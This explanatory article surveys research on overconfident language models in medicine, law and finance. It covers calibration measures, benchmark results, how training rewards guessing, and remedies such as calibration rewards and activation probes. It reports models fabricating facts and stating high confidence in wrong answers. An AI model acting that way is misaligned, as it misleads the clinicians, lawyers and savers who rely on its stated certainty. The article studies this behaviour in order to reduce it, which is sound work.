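# Overconfident AI outputs in medicine, law and finance: why users cannot easily detect them

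## What does it mean for an AI system to be overconfident?

An AI system is overconfident when the certainty it expresses exceeds the share of its answers that are right. Overconfidence matters most where people act on answers they cannot easily check. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (MIT News, April 2026) describes a method for training models to give better confidence estimates and names medicine, law and finance among the fields at risk. It argues that a model that expresses 95% certainty but is right only half the time does more harm than one that is simply wrong, because its users "have no signal to seek a second opinion".

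That argument makes two claims, that there is a 45-point gap and that users miss it. Anyone with enough checked answers can measure the gap. Whether users miss it depends on what they see at the time and what they learn afterwards. The experiments behind the article tested only models, so they don't show whether users miss it.

The systems in question are mostly language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model produces text piece by piece, at each step picking a likely continuation of what came before. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that statements in the text used for the first stage of training aren't labeled true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. Later training makes the model a helpful assistant, and many products add web search, but the model can still easily write fluent text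 whether or not the content is right.

An outside user is a person or institution that uses a system without access to its internals or the provider's test records. In medicine, this may be a clinician reading a suggested diagnosis or a patient typing in symptoms at home. In law, it may be a lawyer preparing a brief or a litigant without a lawyer. In finance, it may be a bank that licenses a model to assess loan applications or a saver asking where to put a pension. These users differ widely in expertise, but all of them have to work from the answer and whatever certainty is expressed with it.

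### The forms that confidence takes

The easiest form of expressed confidence to study is a number, such as "Confidence: 0.78", that the model adds to its answer when a user or researcher asks for one. The model generates this number in the same way as the rest of its text. Wang and Zhang (2026) warn in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that it may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's chance of being right. The numbers are also coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. When they asked for predictions of people's lifespans, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five.

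Hedging phrases such as "probably" are more common in everyday use and harder to interpret. People disagree about what they mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews half a century of research in which "possible" had the widest range of interpretations of any common expression, with some respondents placing it near zero and others near 50%. Researchers who want to score such phrases must first convert them into numbers, using a fixed rule or a second model as judge. Michael and colleagues had no such rule, and dropped 54 responses in which a model had written "maybe" or "I'm not sure".

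Many answers contain neither a numerical confidence estimate nor a hedge. Their unhedged tone still expresses confidence, and this is probably the form of confidence that outside users meet most. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work in which models tended to sound decisive rather than hedge. Judging whether a tone is overconfident requires an independent standard of how much certainty the evidence allows. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gets this standard from short invented stories, each followed by a yes/no question. The model should sound certain if the story contains enough evidence to deduce the answer, and should hedge or decline to answer if it doesn't.

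As a model writes, it assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token, or piece of text. Researchers can read these token probabilities for an answer, but outside users usually cannot, because many commercial models are available only through interfaces that withhold them. Michael and colleagues could not obtain them for OpenAI's o3. Even with access, token probabilities would not settle whether a model is overconfident, because once it has written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, the token C becomes very likely whether or not the reasoning is sound. Studies disagree on whether token probability or stated confidence is the better measure, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can change with the method of comparison, even for identical answers.

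Sampling consistency is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times, and measuring it requires no special access to the model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the lead author's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew, and received three different wrong dates. Any one of these dates would have looked like a fact, but the differences between them show that the model was guessing. Repeated questioning can still miss errors because it measures a model's self-confidence, as the MIT Jameel Clinic notes, and a model can be confidently wrong. When asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 every time, although the correct count is 1.

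### Calibration, discrimination and their measures

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Kalai and colleagues use an analogy with weather forecasting, inspired by the statistician Philip Dawid. A minimal test compares a forecaster's average prediction with the share of days on which it rained. Dawid's stricter test checks each forecast level separately, so it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

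Overconfidence, as Michael and colleagues define it, corresponds to the minimal test:

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers that are right

A negative result means underconfidence. This definition is narrower than the one in psychology, where overconfidence can mean an exaggerated belief that one is better than others, an inflated view of one's own performance, or excessive certainty that one knows the truth. Most tests of AI systems use questions about confidence in a single answer, which cannot distinguish the last two meanings.

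Because the formula works on averages, faults in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a system attaches 100% to half its answers and 40% to the other half, and is right on 70% of each half. Its overconfidence is zero, although neither figure can be trusted. Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this. It sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the size of the gap in each group regardless of its direction, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

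ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total number of answers. The system just described has an ECE of 0.30. ECE does not show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, so the two measures should be used together.

The Brier score needs no groups. It squares the distance between confidence and outcome for each answer and takes the average:

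Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence stated with answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A wrong answer at 90% costs 0.81, while a wrong answer at 40% costs only 0.16. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the research behind the MIT article, build this score into training because it is a "proper" scoring rule: on average, no stated figure earns a better score than the true probability of being right.

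Discrimination, by contrast, depends only on the order of the confidence figures. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies that a tie earns half credit, so a system that gives every answer the same figure scores 0.5, the level of chance. A perfect ranking scores 1.0.

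All these measures require answers that can be marked right or wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that they fail on open-ended text, where many different answers are acceptable. The published figures therefore mostly describe short factual or multiple-choice questions, while much professional work, such as writing discharge summaries and drafting contracts, is open-ended.

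### Three systems with the same accuracy

Suppose three systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Someone comparing only their accuracy would see no difference between them.

| System | Stated confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 60 answers, 40% on the other 40 | 54 of 60, and 16 of 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
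| C | 70% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

System A shows uniform certainty, meaning it gives every answer the same high confidence. Its Brier score is 0.25, because its 70 right answers add 0.01 each and its 30 wrong ones add 0.81 each, for a total of 25 over 100 answers. C's right answers add 0.09 each and its wrong ones 0.49, for a score of 0.21. B's AUROC compares each of its 70 right answers with each of its 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,296 pairs, which score one point each, and 708 pairs are ties, which score half a point each. The total is 1,650 points out of 2,100, an AUROC of about 0.79.

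C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. Suppose a hospital pharmacist has time to verify 40 of the 100 answers. With B, the pharmacist can check the 40 answers marked 40% and find 24 of the 30 errors. With A or C, the pharmacist can only choose 40 answers at random, which will turn up 12 errors on average. C is still more useful than A because its scores accurately reflect the error rate of the whole batch. Knowing that 30% of the answers are wrong may persuade the hospital to check them all or stop using the tool, whereas A's 90% confidence could make the hospital less careful.

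A user who has learned A's record can subtract 20 points from every figure, which turns A into C. No subtraction can turn either of them into B, because their stated figures don't show which answers are doubtful. When a system's confidence is uniform, discounting it corrects the user's general level of trust but doesn't make individual errors easier to find.

As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, the Brier score combines calibration and resolution, which correspond to these two needs, with a third quantity, uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and for all three systems it is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. A's miscalibration adds 0.04 to the score. B's resolution, meaning how far accuracy differs between its two groups, subtracts 0.06. For C, both terms are zero. If a provider publishes only a Brier score, the buyer therefore cannot tell whether the confidence figures match accuracy on average,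 are useful for sorting answers, or both.

Damani and colleagues tested a model that behaved much like System A. They gave it questions with some of the supporting passages removed. After ordinary training, which rewards correct answers and ignores confidence, the model answered 63% of them correctly. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, as one would expect from a system that attached 100% to every answer. The token probabilities for the same answers were almost as inflated, with an ECE of 0.36, but they separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72. The stated confidence, the only one of the two signals an outside user would see, did not separate them at all. This was a small research model, so the result shows that the pattern occurs but not how common it is in commercial products.

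Even with B's level of discrimination, discarding doubtful answers means losing some right ones. If the pharmacist threw away the 40 doubtful answers instead of checking them, the error rate would fall from 30% to 10%, but 16 right answers would be lost. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated system with an AUROC of 0.71, about the average in the studies it reviews. Cutting that system's error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding 52% of its right answers. The loss becomes negligible only at an AUROC of 0.95 or above, which, according to the paper, is far beyond any current method for questions that depend on factual knowledge.

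### Overconfidence, error and fabrication

Overconfidence, unlike an error, is a property of many answers taken together, so a single mistake cannot establish it. A calibrated system will be wrong on about one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, so a doctor who catches one of these errors learns very little about the system's calibration. A system with a low error rate can still be overconfident. If it gives every answer with 99.9% confidence but is right only 95% of the time, then in a setting with 1,000 decisions a day it will make about 50 errors a day, when its stated confidence implies about one.

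A model's measured accuracy depends on whether the count includes questions on which it abstained, or declined to answer. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Their accuracy across all questions was similar, but of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got about a quarter right and gpt-5-thinking-mini nearly half. Accuracy on answered questions is the right measure to compare with stated confidence, because a user who has received an answer needs to know how often the model is right when it answers.

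Fabrication, which researchers often call hallucination, is the production of plausible but false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what the acronym PGGB stands for. All three answers were wrong; one was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and another was an investment fund. People tend to treat error, invention and an unhedged tone as one problem because replies like these combine all three.

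Error, fabrication and overconfidence can occur separately. A model that repeats a popular misconception is wrong but has invented nothing. If a legal research tool invents a judgment but adds that the case may not exist, it has fabricated without sounding certain. If it cites a real judgment but confidently misstates the holding, a lawyer who looks up the citation will find the case, and will discover the mistake only by reading the judgment. Researchers also distinguish errors about the world from errors about the material the user supplied, a division that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adopts from earlier work.

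## How overconfident are current language models, and what makes them so?

Most language models' stated confidence exceeds their accuracy, but the size of the gap depends on the questions. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models on six sets of questions. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which left less room to pick out the most striking result afterwards. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, a gap of 9 points.

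The average combines large differences in both directions. The table shows the eleven models' mean on each set, calculated from each model's published results. Differences were calculated before rounding.

| Question set | Task | Stated confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions with four options | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from a US college admission test | 82% | 94% | −12 |
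| BoolQ | True-or-false general knowledge | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a US law school admission test | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Rating a supplied answer, with about half of the answers false | 69% | 52% | +17 |

Pooling these figures by number of questions gives lower levels than the published averages, 81% and 72%, but the same gap of 9 points.

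The models were underconfident on the two sets where they scored highest and overconfident on the other four. Psychologists have documented the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence only loosely tracks accuracy. Confidence therefore falls less than accuracy when questions get harder, which increases overconfidence, and rises less than accuracy when they get easier, which produces underconfidence.

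Which questions are hard depends on the model. On the logic puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average stated confidence of 86% but got only 36% right, while its o3 model had an average stated confidence of 82% and got 97% right. Someone who saw only the confidence figures would have judged the two models about equally reliable.

### A test in which only the difficulty changes

Logic puzzles and science questions differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to separate difficulty from the other two. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For an American man who has reached 25, it might guess 78 and state a 35% probability that this is within five years of the truth.

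The researchers scored these guesses against life tables from the US Social Security Administration, which list the chance of dying at each age. The true probability that a guess of age k lies within r years is

p(k, r) = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over every age i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the probability that the person lives to age i, given their current age, and qᵢ is the probability that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The formula gives the exact chance of success for every guess, so the researchers could compare stated confidence with a known probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome. Lifespans vary so much that even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average, but a model can still be perfectly calibrated if its stated confidence matches each guess's chance of success.

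On the hardest questions, which allowed a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence when the actual probability of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% when the actual probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by 46 percentage points while the actual probability rose by 82, so the models adjusted to difficulty by little more than half as much as they should have.

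### Results for 2026 models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including several released in 2026. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have met them in training. Some required spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. A fourth group asked for facts that a model has no way to look up, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

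Each question had four options, so a system that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models scored worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation as Pro Preview, came last at 0.367. Newer models are therefore not always better calibrated. The ranking also reflects accuracy, so it is less informative than the finding that Opus 4.6 stated less confidence than its accuracy justified on all four kinds of question. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one person is too few to set a human standard.

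The test is less informative about abstention. The Claude and Gemini 3 models almost never declined to answer and stated low confidence instead. The OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models declined more often, mainly on the book questions and mostly because of copyright, which is unrelated to whether they could have answered correctly.

Models can still be far too confident about problems at the edge of their abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it judged it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. An audit removed problems that had already been solved or had no clear true-or-false answer, leaving 87. The model's stated probabilities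 for these averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found only nine (10.3%).

Solving nine conjectures is a considerable achievement, and the model's stated probabilities helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70, but with so few successes the AUROC is imprecise. The 51-point gap is also not a reliable estimate of overconfidence on ordinary questions, because the probabilities were forecasts of future work rather than confidence in a finished answer, and because a list that a model compiles from its own high estimates will favor problems whose chances it has overestimated. The result still fits the hard-easy effect, and better models may simply move overconfidence to harder problems.

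### Why training rewards guessing

The hard-easy effect explains how overconfidence varies, but not what causes it. Much of it seems to arise late in training. Kalai and colleagues describe models at the end of the first stage of training as calibrated but unable to tell fact from fiction. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), models are also more likely to invent information about concepts that appeared less often in their training text, which is a particular concern in healthcare and law, where specialized terms are common.

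*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after assistant training. On multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points, but it also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities by 13.1 points. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, ECE rose from 6 to 38 points. Putting the questions in the chat format that products use raised ECE by another 2.7 points on average.

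The later training stage causes only part of the overconfidence. When the researchers asked the same models to state a percentage for each option, calibration was already poor before that stage, with ECEs between 0.17 and 0.52, and it was worse afterwards in all six models.

One reason models are overconfident is how developers score their answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Guessing then scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even for a stranger's birthday, where a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the tests that dominate public rankings of models use this kind of scoring, and that developers therefore optimize their models to score well on tests.

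Penalizing errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score from guessing is

p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). A penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of three points above 75%, and a penalty of nine points above 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring of this kind, with a threshold that can vary with the context.

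This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not why a model states 95% confidence in a guess instead of 40%. A score that depends only on the answer is the same whichever figure the model states, so training on that score does not correct inflated confidence, but something else must cause the inflation.

Human preferences may make models overconfident. To make a model more helpful, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people will prefer, and then use its predictions as rewards. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models favored high-confidence responses whether or not they were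 right. Michael and colleagues mention the mechanism only as a possibility. None of these papers includes its own experiment on raters, so the evidence for this cause comes from the earlier studies they cite.

### A reward for accurate confidence

If training ignores the confidence figure, an obvious remedy is to include it in the reward. Damani and colleagues did this with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the training process makes those with high rewards more likely. The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLCR subtracts the Brier penalty from it:

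R = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 1 − 0.01, or 0.99, and a wrong answer scores −0.81.

To see which policy this favors, suppose that an answer has probability p of being right. With probability p the model earns 1 − (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it earns −q². The average reward is therefore

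E[R] = p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The penalty (q − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p, so the model does best by stating p. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, stating 90% gives 0.27 and stating 100% gives 0.20. Under the usual reward, all three would average 0.60.

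Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, this strategy earns zero, less than any answer with some chance of being right. Damani and colleagues also show that not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average even when its confidence is perfectly calibrated, so a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score higher.

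They used the method to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Version of the model | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | Unfamiliar sets: ECE | Unfamiliar sets: AUROC |
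|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| After training with the usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| After RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the unfamiliar sets, it left less than half as much calibration error as the usual reward, but the error still averaged 21 points, which is large. Those sets are the better guide for a hospital or bank, which would use a model on cases unlike its training questions.

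RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty before it states a confidence figure. Most of the benefit came from the reward, not the extra writing. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the usual reward to write the same analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without any analysis.

Changing the reward may not be enough for a model that already states high confidence almost every time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models gave figures below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs that a model produces. Wang and colleagues show that the pressure toward a particular confidence value i is

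πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where πᵢ is the probability that the model states that value, uᵢ is the average reward for stating it, and J is the model's average reward overall. If a model states 40% once in a thousand answers, πᵢ is 0.001, and training barely moves it toward 40% even where 40% would be correct.

Applying RLCR to Qwen3-8B lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC. The model shifted among a few high confidence values without learning to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues did report a gain in AUROC, possibly because they started from a model that had not yet gone through assistant training. Wang and colleagues improved both measures by first training the model on examples with confidence figures spread across the whole range.

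### Does training for reasoning help or harm?

Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration. However, Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were better calibrated than chat models. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error of 0.037, against 0.150 for the six chat models. The reasoning models' stated confidence also correlated more strongly with the true probabilities (0.94 against 0.48).

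The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Damani and colleagues found that the usual reward worsened calibration only on unfamiliar questions. On HotpotQA, it lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose. On unfamiliar questions, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. When they trained on mathematics problems instead, ECE fell on mathematics and rose from 0.45 to 0.49 on other subjects.

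LifeEval suits reasoning models unusually well, because a model can work out the probability it is asked to state, or recall the life tables from its training. Michael and colleagues used another model to search the written reasoning for signs of such recall. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. But recall cannot explain the reasoning models' whole advantage. Two of Anthropic's reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed strong evidence of it in fewer than 1% of their responses, yet both had a lower ECE than any of the chat models.

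On other questions, reasoning models were often only slightly better calibrated than chat models. Their published ECEs on the science questions average 0.06, against 0.07 for chat models. The largest difference was on the logic puzzles, 0.19 against 0.40, where the best-calibrated models were also the ones that solved nearly every puzzle. Reasoning models are not always well calibrated. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the answers in HaluEval, of which 52% were true, its average confidence was 96%.

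Michael and colleagues compared commercial products that differ in size and training as well as in reasoning. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by testing a single model, GPT-5, at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high setting. More reasoning seems to help up to a point, although some of the improvement may come from higher accuracy. Both findings can be true, because longer reasoning can make the confidence a model states with a particular answer more reliable, while training that rewards only correct answers can make its confidence less reliable on unfamiliar subjects.

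### Internal signals of accuracy

A model that reports its confidence inaccurately may still contain better information about how likely it is to be right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined the activations of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers had a model answer each question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They then looked for a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the activations, that predicted this success rate. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found one whose values had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy, without asking the model about its confidence.

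A second direction predicted the model's stated confidence. Miao and Ungar compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 throughout the model. Almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so this result shows that the signals are not aligned, but not that some mechanism separates them.

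The researchers found stronger evidence by changing the activations. Pushing them along the confidence direction moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. The model was only rating its chances, not solving the problems, so its stated confidence could change greatly without any change in its ability. The researchers also built a system that reads the accuracy signal and adjusts the stated confidence to match it, and they report that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

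How researchers ask for confidence also matters. When the models only rated their chances of solving a problem, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When the models solved the problem and rated their confidence in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so signs of high confidence tended to accompany signs of low accuracy. Most confidence tests and most ordinary requests for a confidence figure combine the two tasks.

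*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar gap in a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. The model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, although only 57% were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.805 for a simple classifier using the model's activations.

Cacioli then tried to train the model to state confidence figures that matched how often it was right in ten attempts. The planned version used only questions on which the model's most frequent answer was right, and it failed because nearly every training example carried a high figure. Including the other questions raised AUROC to 0.774, but the model then stated almost no figures except 5% and 95%, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 points. This second version was not part of the registered plan and needs replication, but its result agrees with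 Wang and colleagues' finding that a model needs examples of low confidence before it can learn to express it.

All of this evidence comes from small open models, and it offers little direct help to outside users.

### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. In a chat, the model receives text with labels showing which messages came from the user and which came from the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each possible answer to multiple-choice questions either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply. They asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The question and the answer were identical in both cases.

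The six open models were more confident when the answer was presented as their own. The average difference was 18 points when they stated a percentage, 27 points when they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high", and 16 points when confidence was measured as the token probability of judging the answer true. The effect varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in the larger Qwen3 model and less than 2 in the larger Llama 3.1 model. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, showed differences of 11 points for percentages and 22 for the verbal scale.

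This is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, which would have raised confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly trusts its own output, on the assumption that it would have given a different answer if it had been less confident. The experiment does not test that explanation directly. The researchers inserted all four options in turn, so the models had not chosen most of the answers attributed to them.

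The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and questions without answer options. A simple precaution may therefore be to present a model's answer as the user's own before asking how likely it is to be right. In the multiple-choice tests, this made calibration nearly as good as it was before assistant training, and sometimes better, but did not remove the overconfidence. Only one of four options can be correct, so the confidence figures for all four should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

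## What can a user infer from stated confidence, and how many checked answers would test it?

A user can infer nothing about a particular case from an answer marked "95% sure" without knowing how the system has performed on similar cases. A system that is right half the time could state the same confidence as one that is right 95% of the time. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) argue in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* that users need to know how often the system was right on similar questions for which it stated the same confidence.

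*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) treats a confidence figure as evidence whose strength the user has to estimate. Suppose an AI system reviews computer code and reports 99% confidence that a program is correct. The value of that report depends on how often the system gives it for correct programs and how often for faulty ones. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence,

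P(correct | report) = s × a / [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

where s is the share of programs that are correct, a is the probability of a "99%" report for a correct program, and b is the probability of the same report for a faulty one. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 programs are correct, and that the system reports 99% for 95% of the correct programs and 60% of the faulty ones. It then gives 880 such reports, 760 of them for correct programs, so a "99%" report means about 86%. In a company where only half the programs are correct, the same report from the same system means about 61%. If the system reports 99% for every program, a and b are equal and the report adds nothing to what the user already knew.

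Estimating a and b requires past cases for which the user has both the system's report and a verified answer. Without them, the user may not know where the stated confidence came from. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an annotation tool that assigned a confidence of 1.0 to every label it read from older files.

### Calibrated on average, overconfident on some cases

A good overall record can hide overconfidence on some kinds of case. Suppose a diagnostic system gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and 900 are right, so it is calibrated overall. It gets 846 of 900 common conditions right (94%), but only 54 of 100 rare ones (54%), so it is overconfident by 36 points on rare conditions. A specialist clinic where half the patients have rare conditions would find the same system right only 74% of the time. Because of the hard-easy effect, the overconfidence is likely to be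 in the harder cases, where users are also most likely to want help.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examines a program that estimates how likely an answer from the open model Qwen3-8B is to be right. The researchers had already corrected the program's estimates topic by topic. For computer-security answers that it rated between 70% and 80%, its average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right. Among these answers, only 50.0% were right when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible options, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The program's average confidence was about 76% for both groups.

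Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within each of several groups, which may overlap. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) gives the example of a system that writes about people and should be calibrated for each sex as well as for everyone together. When Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's reasoning to the topic groups, the Brier score fell by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions.

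An outside user can apply the idea by keeping separate records for the groups of cases that matter most. Each group needs its own checked answers, and this approach protects only the groups that someone thought to define.

### When does checking pay?

Stated confidence matters because people use it to decide whether to check an answer. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of a check that would catch the error in time. Checking pays when

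p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

With a $50 check and a $5,000 loss, the user should check unless the chance of error is below 1%.

Suppose the system gives an answer with a stated confidence of 99.5%. The expected loss from trusting the answer appears to be 0.5% of $5,000, or $25, so the user skips the $50 check. If only 90% of answers with this stated confidence are right, the expected loss is $500. Over 100 such answers, the user saves $5,000 on checks but can expect to lose $50,000 through errors.

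Overconfidence changes the decision only when the stated figure and the true rate fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A system that states 95% but is right 85% of the time would not lead this user to the wrong decision, because a 5% chance of error already justifies a check. If a mistake cost only $200, the threshold would be 25%, and the user would be right to trust the answer at either rate. Overconfidence therefore does the most damage when errors are expensive and stated confidence is very high, because a user who believes the figure then has good reason not to check.

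Few checks catch every error. If a check catches a share d of them, the threshold rises to c / (d × L). A reviewer who catches half the errors should therefore check only when the chance of error exceeds 2%.

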